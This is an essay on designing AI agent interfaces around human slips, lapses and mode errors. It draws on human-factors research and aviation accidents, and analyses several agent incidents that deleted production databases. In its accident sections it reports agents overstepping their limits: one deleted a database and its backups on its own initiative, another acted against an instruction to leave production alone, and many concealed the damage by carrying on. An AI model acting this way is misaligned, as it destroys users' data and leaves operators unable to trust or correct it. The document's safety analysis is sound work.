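# Designing AI agent interfaces around predictable human slips and mode errors

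## Slips, lapses, mistakes and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, query databases and call other services. The people who instruct and supervise it make the same ordinary errors they make with any equipment. For example, an engineer might have two database connections open in one tool, one to a test copy and one to the production system that customers depend on. She works on production all morning. After lunch, she types an instruction to clean up the test database and delete anything older than a month, and she presses Enter while the tool is still set to production. Her intention and wording are right, but the instruction goes to the wrong system.

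Psychologists have collected errors of this kind for more than a century. Human factors, the discipline that fits equipment to the people who use it, has drawn design rules from them for cockpits, control rooms and computers. Almost none of that work involved AI agents. It mostly studied errors people made in kitchens, aircraft and early text editors. Where its findings apply to agents depends on what lies between the database and the operator, the person who instructs, configures or supervises the agent.

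### From instruction to action

The model only produces text, and all its contact with the outside world goes through the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a widely used coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that supplies the model's tools and manages the text it receives.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle of OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the operator's instruction with a description of the available tools, the folders the agent may write to and its working directory, then sends this text to the model. The model returns either a message for the operator or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. This message may be a report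 of finished work or a question, and the operator responds next.

The harness checks permissions before it executes a requested tool call. It can run the call, refuse it, or show an approval prompt, which asks the operator to allow or refuse that one action. A setting called the permission mode determines which of these happens for each call. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the operator sees a prompt before file edits and shell commands. In Auto mode, the default for terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

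In the engineer's case, every component works as its makers intended. The model first generates a call to list the tables. The harness runs the query on the selected connection, which is production, and returns the list. The model then generates a call to delete the old rows, and the mode determines whether she sees a prompt.

### How a slip arises

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Norman examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and proposed a mechanism that could produce them all.

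On his account, people store practised actions as schemas, organised units of memory that can each steer a stretch of behaviour. An intention is a parent schema that activates child schemas for the parts of the action, and each child has trigger conditions. A schema takes control when it is active enough and the situation matches its conditions well enough. The two trade off, so a very active schema can take control on a poor match. This arrangement saves effort, because a driver who intends to go home need not think about the turns. But a driver who means to stop at the fish shop, along nearly the same route, needs an extra schema to be active at one particular junction. If it has faded by then, the usual route takes over and he drives straight home.

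Slips can enter at three points: when the person forms the intention, when schemas become active, and when they fire.

Norman classed mode errors and description errors as slips in forming the intention. In a mode error, the person misreads the situation and competently does what would have been right in a different one. In a description error, the person specifies the act too loosely and does it to something similar to the intended object. One of Norman's informants, for example, threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. "The customer database" is a similarly loose description if two databases fit it.

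Some slips happen when a person activates the wrong schema or the right one loses activation. A familiar habit may take over a sequence of actions that resembles it. William James described absent-minded people who went upstairs to change for dinner, took off one garment after another and got into bed. Something in view can also trigger the wrong action. A man standing outside a room wanted to phone a secretary and tell her the room's number, but he dialled that number instead of hers. An operator with the wrong server name on the screen could make the same kind of slip. If activation fades, the person may skip a step or forget what the sequence was for.

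**Triggering errors** occur when the right schemas are active, but one fires too early or never. Norman includes cases in which thinking of an action takes the place of doing it. One person thought of asking for more coffee, never asked, and later complained that there was none. An operator can likewise decide that the agent must leave a certain folder alone but never type the instruction.

Norman's classes are good for finding errors, but he declined to give percentages for any class because observers notice and record errors selectively.

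### Lapses, mistakes and violations

James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by what the person intended. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as a forgotten step. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the plan was wrong and the error is a mistake.

Violations came into the scheme after the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986. Darby (2014) recounts in *Error Messages*, a review of one of Reason's later books, that an unintended slip first left the reactor running at too low a power. The operators then deliberately continued their test in breach of safe procedure. Faulty attention does not explain that second act, which was a violation, meaning a knowing departure from a rule. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes most violations as well-meaning attempts to get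 the job done.

Reason built partly on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who divided human performance into three levels in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). In skill-based behaviour, a person forms an intention and then acts smoothly, without conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from a mental model of the system. Slips and lapses occur at the skill level, and mistakes occur at the other two. An operator may apply a good rule in the wrong situation, such as "restart it if it hangs" during a data migration, or may reason from an incorrect mental model of an unfamiliar platform.

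| What goes wrong | An agent example | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The operator means to name the staging server and types the name of the production server, as she has all week | Slip |
| Habitual approval | After thirty harmless prompts to run tests, the operator presses "allow" on a prompt that proposes a deletion | Capture slip |
| Forgotten step | The operator plans a backup before a migration, answers a colleague's question, then comes back and orders the migration | Lapse |
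| Wrong belief | The operator gives the agent an access token, believing that it covers one narrow function; it also permits deletions | Mistake |
| Checks deliberately switched off | To finish before the weekend, the operator disables all approval prompts, against the team's rule | Violation |

These examples are invented, but the token is similar to one in a real incident. In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. It used a token that, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions.

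Mode errors are hard to place in the table. By Reason's test, the engineer's error looks like a mistake, since she did what she meant to do but had a false belief about which database was selected. Norman calls such an error a slip. MIT's *Reading 4* (2017), a course text on interface design, mostly supports that classification because the user knows the procedure but has misjudged the state of the interface. Norman's label is more useful to a designer because of the remedy it suggests. Calling the error a mistake suggests that the engineer needs teaching, but she already knows what production is and why nobody deletes from it casually. The only thing she didn't know when she pressed Enter was which database was selected.

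### Why skilled people slip, and why training does little about it

Beginners have to attend to each step. With practice, people perform the steps automatically and think about other things, and Reason calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled. By his figures, about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips happen when a strong habit intrudes, and the person carries out a complete, well-organised sequence of actions from another activity that they perform often and have performed recently. In 1982 a Welsh bus driver took a double-decker along a route that he usually drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck and six people died. The driver told the inquest that he had not been thinking of his bus as a double-decker.

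The MIT text estimates a roughly 1 to 5 per cent chance of error on each step of a learned procedure, well below the chance on a step of problem-solving. It still predicts more slips and lapses than mistakes, because people spend most of their time on learned procedures. Its estimates are loose and, it says, vary with context. If each of twenty steps carries an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one error is about 18 per cent.

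Reason names three conditions that promote absent-minded errors: a routine task in familiar surroundings, attention caught by something else, and a change in the plan or the setting. Directing agents seems likely to involve all three, because operators give similar instructions many times a day, turn to other work while the agent runs, and move between projects and environments. This is an inference from older research, and studies of operators would have to confirm it.

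Training helps with mistakes because it supplies missing knowledge, but someone who slips already has the knowledge. HSE states that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, but that better design can make them rarer and the system more tolerant of them. It lists relying on training to prevent slips among the common errors of safety management. A general warning to take care has a similar weakness, because it works only while the person has it in mind, and slips happen when attention is elsewhere.

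The timing of a reminder makes a large difference, though. *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* (Dismukes, 2006) reports that in five of 27 major US airline accidents in which investigators found crew error to be a cause, experienced pilots had left out a step they had performed on thousands of flights. Dismukes's group at NASA had volunteers answer blocks of test questions, interrupted them abruptly with a different block, and counted how often they remembered to go back. Without help, they returned 48 per cent of the time. A written reminder at the start of the interruption raised this to 65 per cent, but so did four seconds of blank screen, so the words themselves added nothing. A short message at the end of the interruption, when the volunteers had to act, raised it to 90 per cent.

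*Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish regulator HSA, fits this pattern. For slips and lapses it recommends better equipment design, checklists, independent cross-checks and fewer interruptions, along with warnings and alarms to detect errors. For mistakes it recommends competence, drills and decision aids. Training can help an operator who misunderstands what a token permits, but one who typed the wrong server name needs something that shows the error at the point of action.

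### What delegation does to a slip

Reason argues that the harm an error does depends far more on the circumstances than on the psychology behind it. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same kind of slip at the controls of a reactor can help to destroy it.

An agent can multiply an operator's error. An engineer who deletes the wrong tables by hand can stop after the first, but an agent may carry one instruction through dozens of actions, as Anthropic describes, or hundreds of tool calls, by Bolin's account, before it returns to the operator. Some damage takes only one call. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. That agent acted on its own initiative, not because of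 an operator's slip, but an agent can carry out an operator's mistaken instruction just as fast.

Delegation also keeps the operator from seeing details that could have alerted her to an error. Norman points out that a person detects a slip only by comparing the act with the intention at the same level of detail. He describes a driver who wanted his passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". When the passenger asked what he wanted done, the driver kept repeating "window" through several frustrating rounds, because he was checking his pronunciation rather than his choice of word. Someone who types a deletion command herself may notice the server name in front of the cursor, or a row count far too large for a test copy. The operator of an agent instead reads a closing message. A message that the test database is now clean would match her intention word for word and hide the error.

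An operator's instructions can also drop out of the agent's working text even when she makes no slip. In long sessions, Claude Code compresses the earlier conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the beginning may be lost. If she said at nine o'clock that the billing tables were off limits, she may believe at noon that the rule still holds.

However, an agent can catch a user's slips, as listeners do in conversation. Many of the errors in Norman's collection came to light only because a listener queried them. Listeners also repair errors silently. One man, told that the special scissors in his hand were "a hair comb", felt that something was off, understood what the speaker meant and fetched another pair. A model may also query an error or repair it silently, since the harness can give it the name of the connection and it can end its turn with a question.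 But it may instead complete the error, even past obstacles that would have stopped a person. The PocketOS agent ran into a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix it by itself.

An agent's ability to catch a slip depends largely on whether the instruction contains something it can check. If an engineer sends "Clean up the test database" to a server with "prod" in its name, a model can detect that the instruction contradicts its target. Without the word "test", there would be no contradiction to detect.

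## Finding the operator's errors in real accidents

Public accounts of accidents with agents usually focus on what the agent deleted. The operator's errors are scattered through the same accounts, and may include a file someone forgot, a setting someone had changed, or a question nobody asked. An investigator can find these errors in four steps.

1. Write the timeline, from logs and messages where they exist and from memory where they don't.
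2. For each point, write down what the operator believed about the system and what state it was actually in. Mark every point where the two differ.
3. Classify the error at each mark as a slip, lapse, mistake, mode error or violation.
4. Name a design that could have caught the error there.

The second step is based on accident research. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, argues that investigators are hampered by knowing too much. They judge the crew against how the flight ended, where the aircraft really was and which instrument mattered, but the crew had only what they saw and understood at the time. Separate columns for belief and fact help investigators avoid attributing their own knowledge to the operator. *Perspective taking*, a short guide for investigators from the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, adds that understanding the operator's view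 has practical value because an action that made sense to one person will probably make sense to someone else later.

Dekker is also wary of the "could have" reasoning in the fourth step. Investigators can always find something that people could have done differently, but that never explains why they did what they did. He accepts this reasoning as a way to look for countermeasures, and the fourth step should use it only for that.

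The columns for the actual state and the operator's beliefs may be easier to fill in for an agent than for a cockpit. A saved session with the tool calls and their results can show the actual state almost line by line, and the operator's messages record part of what she believed.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 his agent, Claude Code, deleted the production system behind the courses, including two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published a timeline of the night. He went through it again in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

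The accident involved Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. The command "terraform plan" compares this file with the configuration the engineer has written and lists the changes needed. "terraform apply" makes those changes, and "terraform destroy" deletes everything recorded in the state file. The same destroy command can therefore remove a few test servers or the infrastructure for an entire business, depending on which state file is in the folder.

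Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put it in the same Terraform project as the course platform, overruling Claude Code's recommendation to use a separate one. At about ten in the evening, he had Claude Code run the plan on his new laptop. He expected five or six new resources but saw about a hundred. Claude Code was already applying the plan because he was running it in a mode that skips permission prompts. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure.

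Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates it had just created and delete only those. In the interview he adds that he also told it to leave production alone and show him the list first. While the agent worked, he archived the Terraform folder on the old computer, moved the archive across and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. He thought the clean-up was finished, but the agent was still deleting. It unpacked the archive, and the production state file replaced the one that listed the duplicates. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner method than deleting resources one at a time. Grigorev found this logical and let the agent run the command.

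At about eleven he found that the course site was down. The database, private network, server cluster and load balancers were gone, along with the nightly snapshots he was counting on. He bought a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. Support staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table in it held 1,943,200 rows.

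His belief and the actual state differed at four points:

| Point | What Grigorev believed | Actual state | Type of error | Design that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, about 10 p.m. | The state file is in shared cloud storage | It is on the old computer, and the new laptop has none | Lapse or mistake | One shared state file that every machine reads; a halt when the state file is empty but the cloud account is not |
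| Handing over the archive | The clean-up is finished | The agent is still deleting | Mistake | A display of unfinished work |
| "Terraform destroy", about 11 p.m. | The active state file lists only the duplicates | It lists production | Mode error | A prompt that names the production database; deletion protection on the database |
| Looking for backups | The nightly snapshots have survived | They disappeared with the database | Mistake | A warning that the snapshots will go too; an independent backup |

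Terraform already had one of these designs. It normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for the operator to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes the destructive command as an auto-approve command, which skips the confirmation.

The table leaves out two of his decisions because he held no false belief when he made them. He knew that the two websites shared one Terraform project and that the permission prompts were off. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) calls a condition like the shared project a latent factor, because it does no harm until some other event triggers it. A search for false beliefs will miss such factors, so the timeline should begin with a list of the conditions that were already in place.

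Switching off the prompts is closer to a violation. Grigorev works alone and broke nobody's rule, but reviewing a plan before applying it is a safe practice, and he writes that delegating the Terraform commands to the agent removed the last safety layer. If a violation includes any deliberate departure from safe practice, this was one. The product also let him switch off the prompts, and a designer can do more about that option than about his willingness to use it.

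### Hard classifications

The error with the missing state file could be a lapse or a mistake. In his timeline, Grigorev writes that he forgot to use the file, which would be a lapse. Further down he writes that he had assumed the file was already in remote storage, which would be a mistake. In the interview he says both that he had forgotten the file was on the old computer and that he had assumed it was in S3, Amazon's storage service.

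Suppose a colleague had asked Grigorev, just before ten, where the state file was. Answering "on the old computer, I still have to copy it" would mean he had a lapse, while "in S3" would mean he had a false belief. His own account makes the second answer more likely. A reminder to copy the file would help someone who had forgotten, but it would do little for someone who thought there was nothing to copy. Grigorev later moved the state file to S3, which deals with both errors. When the evidence doesn't show which kind of error occurred, it is sensible to choose a design that works for either.

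The swapped state file is a mode error, much like that of the engineer who thought her tool was set to the test database. The command "terraform destroy" was reasonable while the folder held the duplicates' state file, but disastrous once it held the production one. The engineer had set her tool to production herself, whereas the agent changed Grigorev's state file without a direct command from him. This was an indirect mode change, so he had no memory of making the switch that might have warned him.

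He teaches Terraform, so he did not lack knowledge. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into the working folder and then run destroy, because he knows exactly what that does. This is plausible, since someone who takes both steps himself is likely to remember the first when he reaches the second. Here the agent took both steps, and he noticed only the second.

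The two accounts differ on how the destroy command came to run. In the post, the agent announces the command and Grigorev does not stop it. In the interview, the agent suggests it and he agrees. The difference matters to a designer because announcing a command and running it unless someone interrupts is a much weaker check than waiting for an answer. Grigorev gave both accounts after he knew the outcome, and only the session log could show what he saw on the screen.

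Press coverage can easily reduce a chain of events like this to one cause. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. But the missing file alone produced only some unwanted duplicates. The agent could delete the database through Terraform because the file had been restored.

Grigorev's summary, that he relied too much on the agent, also needs some care. Over-reliance fits the destroy command well, but it fits the first "apply" less well, since he interrupted that and demanded an explanation. Dekker describes a similar problem in the investigation of a 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia. The investigators took remarks from more than half an hour of flight and attributed them all to the crew's "hurry", although each remark had its own context.

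### What 290 public reports can count

A single case can show how errors combine but not how common they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). Only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a flaw without showing any damage from it.

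The researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand to define labels for impact and cause. An agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers used its labels on the first 100 to cross-check their own, reviewed the rest by hand, and refined the definitions as they went.

They found the model to be a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 (often because a guardrail failed) and the user's review of actions in 105. These figures total 491 across 290 reports, so at least 101 reports must have more than one of these causes. The DataTalks.Club deletion would probably count under both the model and user review. By Grigorev's later account, the agent acted against an instruction to leave production alone, and he had switched off the prompts that might have stopped it.

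The harm was permanent in 40 per cent of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the researchers could tell, with total data loss in 23 per cent and partial loss in 17 per cent. Recovery was easy in 31 per cent and took the user substantial effort in 29 per cent. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83 per cent of the cases where this was known, but the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of the cases where its reaction was known. Grigorev's case was similar. He discovered the loss by checking the website, and the agent told him that the database was gone only when he asked.

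None of these figures measures the rate of mistaken commands. Zhong and colleagues excluded every report in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. That makes sense in a study of misbehaving agents, but it leaves out an engineer who types the wrong server name in a deletion command that the agent then carries out as written. The "user" category does not cover her either, because it concerns people as reviewers of the agent's actions. Of the 105 reports in that category, 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little, with some overlap. The 105 out of 290 reports are therefore not the share of accidents that operators cause.

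Including the excluded reports would not fully solve the problem. People open a GitHub issue when they think a product is at fault, and they have less reason to publish their own typing errors. The collection also doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Norman's caution about selectively recorded errors applies here.

### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025 an AWS service in China was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The Financial Times reported the failure in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's summary of that report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least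 two such outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". The event affected one tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false, and argued that what happened with the cost tool could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Engadget also quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

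The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Amazon agrees that engineers were using Kiro, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. An investigator would need both accounts, because the permissions explain only why a deletion was possible, while the Financial Times account covers why someone or something chose to delete a production environment.

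"Broader than expected" also implies that someone was wrong about the permissions, but Amazon does not say who. If the engineer thought the role was narrow, the error was a mistake, and a display of the agent's actual permissions might have caught it. If an administrator meant to select a narrow role and picked the wrong one, it was a slip, and having a second person check the configuration might have caught it. If the engineer knew how broad the permissions were and broke a rule by going ahead, it was a violation. "User error" could mean any of the three, so a designer cannot use it to choose a safeguard.

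Safety researchers have long objected to treating operator error as the cause of an accident. Woods and colleagues hold that an erroneous action is a symptom, and that an investigation should start from it rather than end there. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, retell the classic supporting case. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied the B-17 bomber, which crashed unusually often on landing. Pilots were retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, because identical switches for the two sat side by side. An inquiry that stopped at "pilot error" would have left the switches unchanged, but Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one and a wedge on the other, and the errors virtually disappeared.

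Dekker's *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* describes how prosecutors charged maintenance workers after the ValuJet crash that killed 110 people. The workers had not put safety caps on oxygen generators, but no caps were available in Miami, where they worked.

Amazon's response to the Kiro incident fits the objection better than its press statement does. The company made peer review mandatory for production access, which changes the conditions for every engineer. Woods and colleagues suggest judging an action against what similar practitioners would have done in the same position. If AWS did not require peer review before December, the engineer who worked without it may have been following common practice.

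A second dispute followed in March 2026, over outages of Amazon's retail site. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company again cited "user error", but this time it added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays press reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The engineer's error looks like a mistake in Reason's sense, since the plan rested on false information. Telling engineers to be careful would not update the wiki or stop the agent from using it.

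Dekker extends the objection to classification itself. He argues that counts of errors mean little because people use "error" to mean the cause of a failure, the failure itself or a departure from some standard. In his view, labels such as "loss of situation awareness" only repeat "human error" in newer words. If he is right, the third step of the procedure would seem to be unsound.

The criticism of classifying errors applies when the analysis stops at the label, but Woods and colleagues classify errors too. They recommend that when people keep confusing two switches, investigators look beneath the surface description for a more general pattern, such as slips of action or mode errors. A class is useful if it leads to a change in the equipment. "Mode error" does, because it directs the designer to how the active state file is displayed, while "over-reliance" mostly directs attention back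 to Grigorev's character. Read and colleagues similarly consider formal error-identification methods useful for anticipating errors and finding remedies, but they report serious doubts about the probabilities that some of these methods assign.

The objection is weakest for plain slips. Dekker wants investigators to find out why an action made sense to the person at the time. This approach works well for Grigorev, whose decision to allow the destroy command was reasonable given what he believed. An engineer who means "staging" and types "production" has no such reason, because her action didn't make sense to her even at the time. Woods and colleagues mostly set slips aside because they were studying how people form intentions, and others had already covered slips at length. To find what triggered a slip like hers, the investigator has to ask which name she had typed all week, what was on the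 screen, and how much the two names looked alike.

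## What aviation and editing studies show about mode errors

Researchers studied mode errors like the engineer's and Grigorev's in text editors and airliners long before anyone directed an AI agent.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the second edition of *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one configuration of a device when the device is in another. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the configuration and a system in which the same input has different effects in different modes.

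Someone who types half a line in capitals because they forgot Caps Lock was on has made a mode error, while hitting S instead of A is an ordinary typing slip. In the Unix text editor vi, the keys h, j, k and l move the cursor in one mode and type letters in the other, so a user who tries to move down three lines may type "jjj" into the document. On the Airbus A320 of 1992, pilots set the autopilot's descent with one knob. Depending on the mode, the number they dialled was either an angle in degrees or a speed in hundreds of feet per minute.

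Writers disagree about who is to blame for mode errors. The Raskin Center's *Modes Are Still Harmful*, an essay on the ideas of the interface designer Jef Raskin, holds that the user is not at fault, because the interface let the user form a false belief about its state. The chapter calls the error a joint breakdown of person and machine. On either view, designers can't stop people from losing track of the mode, but they can give an input fewer meanings or make the mode harder to miss.

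### Sounds, colours and a pedal

*The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) describes an experiment by Monk (1986) in which each keystroke made a sound that depended on the mode. Monk reasoned that people do not always look at the screen while working. The sounds cut mode errors by a third.

Sellen and colleagues call this sound reactive feedback because it comes only after the user has pressed a key. The first wrong key in an editor usually just adds a stray letter, but the first wrong instruction to an agent may cause a deletion, so a signal that follows it could come too late.

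Their own first experiment compared two kinds of feedback that are present before the user acts. Twelve people who knew the vi editor well and twelve who had never used it worked through a text, inserting "errorerror" after each of 75 capitalised words. Every few seconds a second computer beeped, and they had to click a number on it before returning to the editor. In some conditions they pressed "i" to enter insert mode and Escape to return to navigating. In others they held down a foot pedal while inserting text. With each method, the screen either stayed white or turned dark pink in insert mode.

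Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. The choice between pedal and keyboard accounted for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in error counts, and the colour for 4 to 5 per cent. The colour gave experts no further benefit when they had the pedal. People resumed editing faster after an interruption with the pedal, but the pink screen did not affect how quickly they resumed. Sellen and colleagues caution that such comparisons depend on the versions chosen, and that a flashing screen, for example, might have done better.

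The figures are ranges because some keystrokes were hard to classify. Experts often pressed Escape when they were already in navigation mode, just to make sure. This only makes the editor beep, and a person who does it may hold no belief about the mode, so the researchers analysed the results with and without these presses. They excluded errors in which a letter came less than 200 milliseconds before the matching pedal movement, because they judged that the person knew the mode but had moved hand and foot slightly out of step.

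The experts made more mode errors on average than the novices, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers suggest that experts can tolerate more errors because they correct them so quickly. Relying on quick correction would work badly for an operator when the error is a deletion.

### Why people forget a held state less often

To test whether the pedal worked simply because it left the fingers free, Sellen and colleagues gave fifteen vi experts a second pedal that latched, so that one press switched insert mode on and another switched it off. The held pedal produced significantly fewer errors than the latching pedal or the keyboard. With the doubtful Escape presses excluded, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard. The held pedal's advantage after interruptions was similar in size to before, but not statistically significant this time.

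The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from actively maintaining the mode. A person who uses a muscle to hold a mode on feels the tension throughout, without having to look at anything. Users are already looking at the text, and a colour is easier to ignore than pressure on the foot. A held mode also ends when the person lets go, unlike Caps Lock, which stays on if forgotten. The experiments do not separate the effort of holding from the sensation of pressure, so the researchers propose a test in which a device presses on the user's arm while a mode is active.

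Raskin later used the term quasimode for a state that lasts only while the user holds down a control. Shift and Caps Lock both produce capitals, but only Shift is a quasimode. Quasimodes suit short, frequent departures from a main task, such as typing one capital or dragging an icon, better than long ones. Some participants expected their foot to tire eventually from holding the pedal. A single pedal also distinguishes only two states. An operator could hold a key while sending a single instruction to production, but not for the hour that an agent spends on a task.

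### Modes that change without a command

In vi, modes change only when the user gives a command, but cockpit automation can also change modes by itself. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots coped with this automation. They first looked at pilots' experience with the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, and then ran experiments. They argued that each added mode gives the pilot more flexibility in how to do a task, but also requires the pilot to know how the mode works, decide when to use it, and keep track of whether it is active and what it is doing.

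*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) draws on earlier research and describes mode awareness as understanding both what the system is doing now and what it will do next. When pilots lose that understanding, the automation does things they did not expect. Researchers call these events "automation surprises", a term Andre and Degani consider common but ill-defined.

Degani had such a surprise in his own car. On a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. At his exit he lifted his foot off the accelerator, expecting the car to slow down before a curve into a busy intersection. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car jolted forward. He lost control of it, but no other cars were there.

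Andre and Degani drew a diagram of the system's states to find out what had gone wrong. The controls looked the same whether the driver had only switched the cruise control on or had also set a speed and then overridden it with the accelerator. The car would keep slowing down in the first case and hold 40 in the second. Even a driver who fully understood the system would have to remember which case applied, because the controls didn't show it. An indicator light might have helped Degani, but more training would not have. Grigorev's swapped state file caused a similar problem.

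### Air Inter 148

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain in darkness and cloud, about ten nautical miles short of the runway. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. They planned to approach the runway from one end and then circle round to land from the other, while the controller expected a direct approach. They discovered the mismatch only when they were close to the airport. To avoid a delay, the captain changed his plan and accepted radar guidance back to the start of the direct approach. In his new briefing he correctly converted the 5.5 per cent slope on the chart into a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

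At 18:17:53 the aircraft began its last turn, with the autopilot almost certainly in the mode that combines heading with vertical speed. Air Inter's procedure required the captain to select the other mode, which combines track with flight path angle, before this turn. The commission thought he might have delayed this because the controller was giving him headings to follow. The turn was too tight. Both pilots concentrated on lining up with the runway while setting the flaps and lowering the landing gear.

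The captain started the descent at 18:19:39, at the correct distance from the airport. About twenty seconds later the aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet per minute instead of the intended 800 or so. At 18:20:09 he noticed that the airspeed was high and began to extend the airbrakes, without asking why it was rising. Twelve seconds later he said something about watching the descent, but the co-pilot interrupted with a report on the line-up. At 18:20:36 an automatic voice called "two hundred", the height in feet, and the aircraft hit the mountain a second later. It had lost about 2,400 feet in just under a minute, when it would have lost less than 800 at the intended rate.

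The captain probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but set a descent speed of 3,300 feet per minute instead. One knob set both values, and each click was worth 0.1 degrees or 100 feet per minute, so he would have turned it 33 clicks in either mode and felt no difference. The display would have shown "-3.3" in angle mode, and in speed mode it showed "-33" in the same window, in digits three times the size of the letters that named the mode. The button for changing mode was some distance away in the centre of the panel, and an identical button, for showing altitude in metres, was right beside the knob.

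Neither flight recorder stored the active mode, so the investigators had to infer it. When a pilot changes mode during a manoeuvre, the autopilot takes the current heading or descent as its new target, which jolts the control surfaces. The recording showed no such jolt, so the mode had not changed since the start of the turn. The investigators then simulated the flight in both modes. In angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, gave only about 3,050 feet per minute. The autopilot also begins to ease off before it reaches its target. On the recording, it did so at about 2,250 feet per minute, which matched the simulation for speed mode. The simulated figure for angle mode was 1,965.

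The captain's belief is much less certain. The commission considered three explanations:

- He believed that angle mode was active, because he had forgotten to change mode or had pressed the wrong button.
- He knew that speed mode was active but dialled "33" mechanically, because 3.3 was the number from his briefing.
- The control panel malfunctioned.

The commission judged the first two explanations quite probable and a malfunction improbable. Only the false belief about the mode fits the definition of a mode error. If the captain knew the mode and dialled the remembered number, he made a slip. *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, reports that the investigators found an accidental selection of vertical speed "highly probable". That is stronger than the commission's own wording, and the investigators did not treat a mode error as proven.

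The commission could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the panel's layout and the accident, but it thought the design made confusion likely, especially for a crew new to the aircraft. Pilots often made this kind of error in training. Reported incidents suggested that, in service, a crew failed to notice one for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours, which would be about fourteen cases in the 1.4 million hours that A320s had flown by the end of 1992. After the accident, the display was changed so that a vertical speed of 3,300 appears as "-3300". The longer number can alert a pilot who has the wrong mode in mind or who has dialled the right digits by rote.

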